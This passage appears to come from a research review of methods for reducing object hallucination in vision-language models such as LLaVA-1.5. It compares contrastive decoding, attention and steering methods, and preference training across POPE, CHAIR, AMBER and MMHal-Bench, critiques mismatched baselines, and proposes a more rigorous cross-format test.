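Shin tested a form of contrastive decoding that subtracts what the model would predict from the text alone. An earlier method, M3ID, uses the same idea. The tests used LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding, on POPE and on detailed captions of 500 MS-COCO images. A gated version subtracts only where the model has chosen a content word that the image made less probable.

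| Contrast | POPE accuracy, adversarial | False yeses | False noes | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.58% | 141 | 253 | 51.4% | 25.7% | 79.1% | 83.6 |
| Noisy image | 80.71% | 220 | 243 | 52.6% | 26.0% | 78.4% | 82.6 |
| No image | 84.50% | 125 | 247 | 54.8% | 28.2% | 78.8% | 69.8 |
| No image, gated | 84.50% | 125 | 247 | 52.8% | 27.7% | 80.2% | 81.3 |

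On POPE, removing the image reduced both wrong yes answers and wrong no answers, which a shift toward either answer cannot do. It corrected 38 answers and made 16 correct ones wrong, a difference that remains significant after allowing for the three settings (*p* = 0.012). The gain appears to be real, though it is under one point.

In the captions, the share of mentioned objects that were invented rose by 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 4.7. Someone who ran only POPE would conclude that the model now fabricates less, and someone who ran only CHAIRi would conclude the reverse. (Shin's own version of the CHAIR word list gives higher scores than other groups get, so only the differences are informative.)

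The captions also became 16% shorter with almost no loss of recall. They may have repeated correct objects less often, which would raise CHAIRi without any new fabrication. But the gated version's captions stayed nearly full length, and their CHAIRi still rose by 2.0 points (0.1 to 4.1). The rise in CHAIRs was not significant for either version.

Shin suggests that the subtraction works differently partway through a caption. The model without the image still has the text written so far, which was based on the image. If that text mentions a plate and a knife, "fork" becomes a likely next object with or without the image, and the subtraction penalizes it even if the image shows a fork. Shin did not test this explanation. He also chose the strength of the subtraction using POPE questions, and a weaker setting might do less harm to captions.

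### VCD on captions

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) also applied VCD to captions with greedy decoding, both to a base model and to a version trained on the RLAIF-V preferences to hallucinate less. These results and the other available reruns point the same way:

| Source | Model | Decoding | CHAIRs | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | not named | greedy | 21.6% → 25.4% | 7.2% → 8.1% |
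| Yin and colleagues | not named | sampling | 23.2% → 25.8% | 7.7% → 8.3% |
| Shin | LLaVA-1.5-7B | greedy | 51.4% → 52.6% | 25.7% → 26.0% |
| *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* | base model | greedy | – | 14.4% → 15.0% |
| *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* | trained on RLAIF-V | greedy | – | 3.4% → 5.1% |

Fazli and colleagues also found higher CHAIRs with VCD on all three of their models. None of these reruns shows VCD reducing fabrication in captions, though several of the increases are too small to distinguish from chance. In Shin's test, VCD-style contrast removed all the invented objects from 54 captions and introduced some into 60 that had none.

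VCD increased fabrication most clearly in the model trained on RLAIF-V. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* compared this model's VCD captions with its ordinary captions, which were stopped early to match the VCD captions' recall. CHAIRi was 1.75 points higher with VCD (interval 0.93 to 2.52), so the increase was not simply due to the model mentioning more objects. For the base model, the difference was 0.76 points, and the interval included zero.

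VCD might also affect captions indirectly. Chen and colleagues found that VCD and four other contrastive methods made sampled captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B more descriptive, with more adjectives, numbers and spatial phrases. To test whether this wording matters, they had the model continue 120 captions from either a plain opening or one with added description but no added objects. The continuations contained an invented object 31.7% of the time after the descriptive openings and 20.0% after the plain ones, though CHAIRi hardly changed (23.7% to 24.1%).

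In the original test of VCD on open-ended text, Leng and colleagues used GPT-4V instead of CHAIR, having it grade answers about 24 images for accuracy on a ten-point scale. With VCD, the average score rose from 3.2 to 4.2 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 4.8 to 6.7 for Qwen-VL. With so few images and a sampled baseline, these gains could come from chance, the discard rule or bias in GPT-4V's grading.

### The case for contrastive decoding

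Leng and colleagues' comparison was fair because they sampled both with and without VCD, and someone who has to sample would get more accurate POPE answers by using it. But for yes/no questions, greedy decoding takes less compute and is usually at least as accurate. Shin's greedy baseline in the adversarial setting (83.6%) is higher than Leng and colleagues' sampled result with VCD (80.9%), although the two used different sets of questions.

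Shin also used fewer noise steps on POPE than Leng and colleagues did (500 instead of 999). He did not tune the number, and he does not present the result as a reproduction of VCD. This weakens his finding that the noisy image lowered accuracy in all three settings (significantly in two), but not the caption results, because Leng and colleagues also used 500 steps for open-ended text.

The effect also depends on the model. The noisy-image contrast significantly lowered accuracy in every setting on LLaVA-1.5-13B but made no significant difference on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B. Using no image for the contrast raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy in the random setting from 89.9% to 91.1%, but all 69 answers that changed across the three settings went from no to yes, and false yeses rose in each setting. The strongest evidence for VCD is still from InstructBLIP, which had fewer false yeses and no loss of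 recall in the original results. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Shin tested InstructBLIP on POPE, so it is unclear how much of that gain would remain when compared with a greedy baseline.

If denying a spoon that is in the picture also counts as hallucination, then VCD did reduce hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's yes/no answers, by cutting omissions. That is a reasonable description, and Si and colleagues reached a similar one. But VCD was originally presented as a way to remove objects that are not in the picture, and the number of those increased.

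Later variants may do better, but their baselines need the same scrutiny. Tong and colleagues' method subtracts predictions made from the earliest layer of the image encoder, which captures little more than edges and colours. In the adversarial setting, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% with sampling to 82.1%, and lowered the false-yes rate from 14.5% to 10.2%. But plain greedy decoding did better on both measures in Yin and colleagues' tests, with 83.6% accuracy and a 9.0% false-yes rate.

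*Contrast Where It Matters* (2026) has more promising caption results. Its method, VEGD, lowered both CHAIR scores at limits of 64 and 128 tokens. Recall rose on most models and the captions were about as long or longer, so leaving objects out cannot explain the improvement. The paper compares VEGD with "regular" decoding. If that means sampling, as it does in Leng and colleagues' tables, comparing it with greedy decoding would show how much of the gain comes from the contrast.

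## Which mitigation gains hold in more than one format?

Visual contrastive decoding changed yes/no answers without reducing fabrication in captions. Many newer methods have reported gains in both formats. Those gains can be compared across six papers from 2026, because each tested LLaVA-1.5-7B in at least two formats.

Three of the methods change the model's attention. ILVAD (Xie, Hua and colleagues, 2026, *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting*) strengthens attention to image regions that stand out in some of the model's layers but not in others. HAVAE (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*) strengthens the heads that put the most attention on the image, not counting patches of uninformative background. CRG (*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating*) weakens the influence of text in heads where text and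 image favour different outputs.

Two of the mitigations are steering methods, which add a fixed direction to the model's internal states. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMAS, which chooses the direction according to the question. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MESA, which is meant to find a direction that reduces hallucination without changing caption length or vocabulary.

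In *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe PSRD, which uses a small reward model to check each phrase as the main model writes it and tries alternatives to phrases that score badly. They also list results for versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B retrained by other groups. These include HSA-DPO and RLAIF-V, which were trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and EOS, which was trained with Yue and colleagues' method for letting captions end sooner.

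All figures in the table are percentages except length. The false-yes rates are calculated from other POPE scores and are approximate.

| Method | CHAIRs | Recall | Length | POPE accuracy | False-yes | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover | MMHal-Bench rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVAD | 48.6 → 32.6 | – | 83 → 82 | 84.5 → 85.8 | 20 → 17 | – | – | 67 → 62 |
| HAVAE | 48.2 → 18.2 | – | – | 84.8 → 86.2 | 20 → 15 | – | – | – |
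| CRG | 52.8 → 34.2 | 77.3 → 77.8 | 93 → 98 | 81.4 → 87.7 | unclear | 8.3 → 4.6 | 49.4 → 53.3 | 65 → 51 |
| DMAS | 51.0 → 30.8 | – | – | 81.4 → 86.8 | 10 → 13 | 11.6 → 4.9 | – | – |
| MESA | 48.8 → 31.0 | 77.7 → 75.8 | 99 → 94 | 81.4 → 87.0 | 25 → 11 | 10.6 → 6.4 | 50.9 → 50.4 | – |
| PSRD | 46.3 → 10.1* | – | – | 82.0 → 86.1 | 10 → 13 | 7.8 → 3.9 | 51.0 → 48.2 | 76 → 49 |
| HSA-DPO | – | – | – | – | – | 7.8 → 2.1 | 51.0 → 47.3 | 76 → 48 |
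| RLAIF-V | 46.3 → 10.5* | – | – | – | – | 7.8 → 2.9 | 51.0 → 50.2 | – |
| EOS | 46.3 → 40.3* | – | – | – | – | 7.8 → 5.1 | 51.0 → 49.1 | 76 → 59 |

(* From Object HalBench, another caption test that reports CHAIR.)

Every method improves every headline score, but not every method lowers the false-yes rate. DMAS and MESA both raise average POPE accuracy from 81.4% to about 87%. MESA's gain comes from the model affirming fewer absent objects. With DMAS, the model affirms slightly more of them, and accuracy rises because recall goes from 73% to 87%. PSRD's POPE gain also comes from the model missing fewer objects that are present.

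### Baselines that differ between papers

The unmodified model is the same in every row, yet its false-yes rate ranges from 10% to 25%, its MMHal-Bench rate from 65% to 76%, and its AMBER CHAIR from 7.8% to 11.6%. Differences in prompts, decoding, answer parsing and judges can all cause this variation.

Some papers also reuse old baselines. In the DMAS and CRG papers, the MS-COCO scores without mitigation match those that Leng and colleagues obtained by sampling in 2023, but the scores with mitigation come from greedy decoding. Part of each method's POPE gain is therefore probably due to greedy decoding. In the adversarial setting on MS-COCO, accuracy is 83.1% with DMAS, 83.2% with MESA, 82.2% with PSRD and 84.4% with CRG. Unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 83.6% with greedy decoding in two other groups' tests, so only CRG beats it, by 0.8 points.

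Some of CRG's own POPE figures are impossible on a balanced test. In the popular setting, CRG reports an accuracy of 88.40% and an F1 of 86.54% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which on a balanced test would imply a false-yes rate of about −2%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the random setting, the implied rate is −12%. Either at least one score in each pair is wrong, or the questions were not balanced.

### Do the same methods gain most in each format?

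Four of the papers compare enough methods to correlate the gains. The table gives rank correlations, with gains signed so that higher is better. The last column leaves out the method each paper introduces.

| Source of results | Methods | Formats compared | All methods | Without the paper's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILVAD paper | 10 | CHAIRs and POPE accuracy | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| ILVAD paper | 10 | CHAIRs and MMHal-Bench rating | 0.28 | 0.02 |
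| ILVAD paper | 10 | POPE accuracy and MMHal-Bench rating | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| MESA paper | 7 | CHAIRs and POPE accuracy | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| MESA paper | 7 | AMBER captions and AMBER yes/no F1 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| CRG paper | 7 | CHAIRs and POPE accuracy | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| PSRD paper | 10 | AMBER CHAIR and MMHal-Bench rating | 0.81 | 0.82 |

The ILVAD results are the best controlled, because Xie and colleagues used greedy decoding and the same prompts for every method except beam search. They also show the weakest agreement, with a correlation of 0.37 across ten methods (95% interval −0.34 to 0.81). Noise must account for some of this weakness, since the POPE changes are all under 1.5 points and MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions.

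The same comparison included beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and picks the most probable. It was an unintended control, since it wasn't designed to reduce hallucination. It raised POPE accuracy by 0.9 points, a larger gain than seven of the nine mitigation methods gave, but it also raised CHAIRs by 3.5 points, which means more hallucination.

In the MESA paper, four methods (VCD, ICD, VAF and ICT) raised average POPE accuracy on MS-COCO by 2 to 5 points but made CHAIRs worse. A study that used only POPE would have counted all four as successes. However, the results don't divide simply into captions and questions. Gains on the two caption tests, CHAIRs and AMBER CHAIR, correlate at 0.86, but gains on the yes/no questions in POPE and AMBER correlate at only 0.25. POPE is the test whose gains differ from the rest. This could be because AMBER's questions also cover attributes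 and relations, or because VCD's POPE scores are again the 2023 ones, but seven methods are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

Chen and colleagues report an even larger conflict between formats for VISTA, the steering method that lost much of its caption gain when a minimum level of recall was required. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VISTA cut CHAIRs from 48.2% to 15.6%, but the false-yes rate on POPE rose from about 20% to 27%. They mark the CHAIR score as potentially unreliable.

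### Why published methods improve everywhere

A method that improves captions but harms yes/no answers is hard to present as a cure for hallucination, so researchers have reason to keep adjusting it or to drop it. This selection can make a useless method appear to help in every format. Suppose each version of a useless method has an even chance of looking better in each of three formats, independently. A single version then has a 1 in 8 chance of looking better in all three. With ten independent versions, the chance that at least one does is 74%.

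Researchers also tune their own method and usually run the others with default settings. The tuned method then scores best on nearly everything, which raises the correlation between formats. In the ILVAD comparison, leaving that method out removes most of the agreement between formats.

Tuning can even differ by benchmark. CRG has two main hyperparameters and uses a different pair of values for each POPE setting, for CHAIR, for MMHal-Bench, for MME (a general vision test) and for each half of AMBER. The LLaVA-1.5 results therefore come from eight versions of the method, and nobody has shown that a single version achieves all the gains. One version might come close, because the method isn't very sensitive to these values. ILVAD uses one hyperparameter value for yes/no questions and lower values for captions.

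### Where the formats come apart: dynamic activation steering

DMAS combines two kinds of steering vector, and Yin and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with each one removed. The method works as follows:

1. Take questions from AMBER and SEED, a multiple-choice benchmark, and sort them into four groups by meaning.
2. Give the model each question with its correct answer, then with a wrong one. The average difference in the activity of the attention heads is the group's truthfulness vector.
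3. For the visual vector, compare a clear image, paired with a sentence listing objects detected in it, with a noisy version paired with a sentence listing absent objects.
4. For each new request, choose the truthfulness vector of the group with the most similar questions, and add both vectors to the heads where the differences were largest.

The POPE results below come from adversarial questions about GQA images, while CHAIR uses MS-COCO images. Recall and the false-yes rate are POPE figures, partly calculated from accuracy and F1.

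| Vectors used | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | POPE accuracy | POPE recall | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30.8% | 11.4% | 81.7% | 86.1% | 22.7% |
| Truthfulness only | 34.2% | 11.7% | 81.7% | 85.9% | 22.6% |
| Visual only | 42.4% | 13.2% | 81.4% | 84.8% | 22.0% |
| None | 51.0% | 15.2% | 75.1% | 79.2% | 29.0% |

Removing the truthfulness vector increases the number of captions with invented objects by 58 out of 500. On POPE, removing it lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, and the model gives about ten fewer false yes answers. The vector therefore appears to account for most of the mitigation's gain on CHAIRs but almost none on POPE.

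In the POPE column, either vector alone produces at least 95% of the accuracy gain from using both. The two vectors might correct the same errors. A simpler explanation is that the row without vectors came from sampling and the other three from greedy decoding. In that case, the vectors may have contributed little to the POPE gain.

A sampled baseline can't explain the whole caption gain, because CHAIRs also differs between the three steered versions. But the truthfulness vector may be making captions shorter or more cautious. With both vectors, CHAIRs falls by 40% and CHAIRi by only 25%, as we would expect if the captions mentioned fewer objects. Yin and colleagues don't report recall or caption length, so this explanation is a guess.

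The different image collections might also contribute. On MS-COCO, the source of the captioned images, the full method raised the average false-yes rate from about 10% to 13%, so there the results in the two formats changed in opposite directions.

Little of the gain on AMBER comes from overlap between the test and the AMBER questions used to build the vectors. When Yin and colleagues built the vectors from POPE instead, yes/no F1 on AMBER was 86.0%, compared with 87.2% for the original vectors and 71.2% for the unmodified model.

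### The best evidence for real reductions

RLAIF-V training has the strongest caption results. On AMBER, it cut CHAIR by 63% and the share of captions with an invented object from 36.4% to 16.0%, while Cover fell by less than a point. Its gain on Object HalBench was even larger. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* also found a much lower CHAIRi for a model trained on RLAIF-V than for its base model. Amirloo and colleagues quoted a higher MMHal-Bench rating for RLAIF-V, which adds some support from a third format. This comparison has no POPE results for RLAIF-V, so it isn't clear whether the training also reduces false yes answers.

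HSA-DPO lowered AMBER CHAIR further, but Cover fell by 3.7 points. Its MMHal-Bench rate fell by 28 points, far more than chance would produce on 96 questions if the same judge scored both versions. Different judges may have scored them, though. The results table has many gaps, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues took some of the results from other papers.

Among the methods that don't retrain the model, MESA has some of the most complete evidence. It lowered CHAIRs by 17.8 points and recall by 1.9 points, and made captions 5% shorter. In Fazli and colleagues' results, a similar loss of recall accompanied a drop of about four points in CHAIRs, so saying less explains only a small part of MESA's gain. On AMBER, MESA lowered CHAIR by 40% and Cover by half a point. Its POPE gain is less convincing because the baseline has an unusually high false-yes rate and MESA's final score is no higher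 than that of ordinary greedy decoding elsewhere.

CRG looks even better on captions and MMHal-Bench, with no loss of recall, but its separate tuning and impossible POPE scores make it harder to trust. Excluding the Object HalBench results, HAVAE has the lowest reported MS-COCO CHAIRs in the table, and its caption F1 is almost unchanged (76.4% to 76.7%). If that F1 uses 1 − CHAIRi as precision, recall fell from about 69% to 64%, which could account for about a third of the drop in CHAIRs.

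Whether a mitigation's gain holds can depend heavily on the model, as it does with PSRD. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, PSRD lowered AMBER CHAIR from 6.7% to 4.7% and raised Cover from 49.4% to 52.0%. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, CHAIR fell from 7.1% to 4.7%, but Cover also fell, from 55.8% to 45.3%. Much of the CHAIR improvement on that model probably comes from mentioning fewer objects.

Xie and colleagues tested longer captions with CapMAS, a benchmark that scores factuality and coverage separately. For each of 400 images, a language model merged five captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B into one. GPT-4o then judged whether each claim in the merged caption was true (factuality) and answered questions about the image using only the caption (coverage).

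| Method | CHAIRs | POPE accuracy | CapMAS factuality | CapMAS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 84.5% | 62.8 | 33.3 |
| VHR | 34.5% | 84.7% | 62.5 | 25.8 |
| ILVAD | 32.6% | 85.8% | 65.5 | 34.8 |

VHR, an earlier attention method, cut CHAIRs by 14 points with almost no change in caption length. But on CapMAS its captions were no more accurate and contained much less information. ILVAD improved on both measures. Its 2.7-point gain in factuality is modest next to its one-third reduction in CHAIRs, but the gain is harder to explain by captions leaving things out.

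All of this evidence comes from programs and judge models. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini even to judge the quality of PSRD's writing, and it rated PSRD's text better than another method's in 48.5% of cases and worse in 37.5%. Blind comparisons by human raters of captions from before and after mitigation would provide much stronger confirmation.

### Newer models

Xie and colleagues also tested ILVAD on seven newer models:

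| Model | CHAIRs | Length | POPE accuracy | False-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 29.2% → 25.8% | 158 → 153 | 88.7% → 88.9% | 9.7% → 12.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 20.8% → 17.8% | 87 → 83 | 89.3% → 89.5% | 7.5% → 7.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.6% → 21.6% | 144 → 137 | 83.3% → 83.9% | 1.1% → 1.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 21.2% → 16.8% | 100 → 104 | 88.2% → 88.3% | 9.0% → 8.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 26.2% → 17.6% | 146 → 136 | 89.2% → 89.4% | 6.4% → 6.3% |
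| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.6% → 45.2% | 317 → 311 | 89.2% → 89.8% | 7.5% → 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.1% → 50.6% | 326 → 318 | 89.8% → 90.0% | 7.2% → 7.5% |

For every model, fewer captions contained invented objects, and caption length changed by no more than 7%. This is fairly good evidence that the caption effect isn't limited to LLaVA-1.5, although recall figures would make it stronger. POPE accuracy also rose for every model, but the calculated rate of answering "yes" about absent objects rose for five of the seven. Qwen3-VL-8B's entire POPE gain came from denying fewer objects that were present. Its hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 35.4% to 32.6%, a difference of about three questions.

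DMAS also lowered CHAIRs for Qwen2.5-VL, from 47.4% to 43.2%. That baseline is almost twice as high as the one in Xie and colleagues' test, so researchers can't compare gains across papers without knowing how each group generated its captions.

### Asking POPE's questions of captions

Formats are easier to compare if they cover the same objects in the same images. Chen, Zhao and colleagues moved towards this with OPOPE (offline POPE) in *HALC* (2024), a paper on a decoding method. The model describes the image, and a program then checks whether the description mentions each object that POPE would ask about. A mention counts as a yes and anything else as a no.

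The earlier caption, "A person with a brown dog and a frisbee," was for a photograph of a person, a dog, a bench and a car. The six questions were about a person, a dog, a car, a frisbee, a backpack and a bicycle. OPOPE gives a yes for the person, the dog and the frisbee, so recall is 2/3 and the false-yes rate is 1/3. When asked directly, the same model had the same false-yes rate but a recall of 3/3. The fabricated frisbee counts as an error in both formats, and the results differ only because the caption left out the car.

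OPOPE makes false-yes rates comparable in principle, but leaving a car out of a caption is not the same as saying there is no car, so its scoring gives precision much more weight than recall. It also misses most invented objects. About half of LLaVA-1.5's captions contain at least one, so 500 captions would contain about 250 or more. POPE's random setting samples only three of the roughly 77 absent classes per image, so it would cover about 10 of those 250. The adversarial setting should catch more, because models tend to invent objects that fit the scene.

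Later tests address each problem separately. THRONE uses captions and POPE-Complete uses questions to cover all 80 MS-COCO classes in the same images. CapMAS lets the judge answer "I don't know" when the caption doesn't settle a question, which distinguishes omissions from wrong claims.

Even small changes within the yes/no format can reverse a mitigation's effect. Chen and colleagues report that Devils, an earlier attention method, lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's accuracy on ordinary POPE from 82.6% to 71.4% but raised it on a chat version from 85.4% to 87.8%. A cross-format test should therefore include more than one way of asking yes/no questions.

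### A test that could tell a real gain from an artifact

A convincing test would use one fixed version of each method, tuned on images that don't appear in the test. It would have these parts:

1. Two people label every class on a fixed list as present, absent or ambiguous in each image, and the researchers drop the ambiguous pairs.
2. The model answers a yes/no question about each remaining pair, in at least two wordings. It also describes the image and answers open questions about it. A judge that sees only the text marks whether each description or answer affirms the object, denies it or leaves it out.
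3. The researchers run the unmodified model themselves with greedy decoding, using the same prompts and the same parsing program.
4. Sham methods provide controls. For questions, the sham adds a constant to the score for "yes" or "no". For captions, it makes the model stop sooner.
5. The researchers adjust each sham until its recall matches the method's, then compare false-yes rates for questions and false mentions for captions. They also report caption length, and compare captions cut to the same length.
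6. Human raters check a random sample of the outputs without knowing which version produced them.

The pairs should come from the full list of classes. If they came from the unmodified model's own mistakes, any method would seem to help, because some of those mistakes would disappear on a second run with a new prompt.

As with MMHal-Bench, only the pairs on which the two versions differ matter. If the method removes *b* fabrications and introduces *c* new ones, a simple test of the difference is:

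- *z* = (*b* − *c*) ÷ √(*b* + *c*)

A value above about 1.96 would be unlikely to arise by chance if the pairs were independent. Pairs from the same image are not independent, so the researchers should compute the final interval by resampling whole images.

A test with yes/no questions can be small. Suppose a method changes 3% of the answers about absent objects from wrong to right and 1% from right to wrong. About 780 pairs of an image and an absent class would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Captions need many more pairs, because a caption mentions very few of the absent classes. If a method removed false mentions from 0.5% of the pairs and added them to 0.25%, the same chance of detection would require about 9,400 pairs. With 77 absent classes per image, that is only 122 images, though several hundred would be safer because errors cluster within images.

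A method that reduces fabrication in general should beat the matched sham in every format. One that only changes the threshold for saying yes would do no better than the sham on questions, and one that only shortens captions would do no better than early stopping. A method that beats the sham on captions but not on questions would still be a real improvement in captioning, though a POPE score would not be evidence of it because POPE tests only questions.
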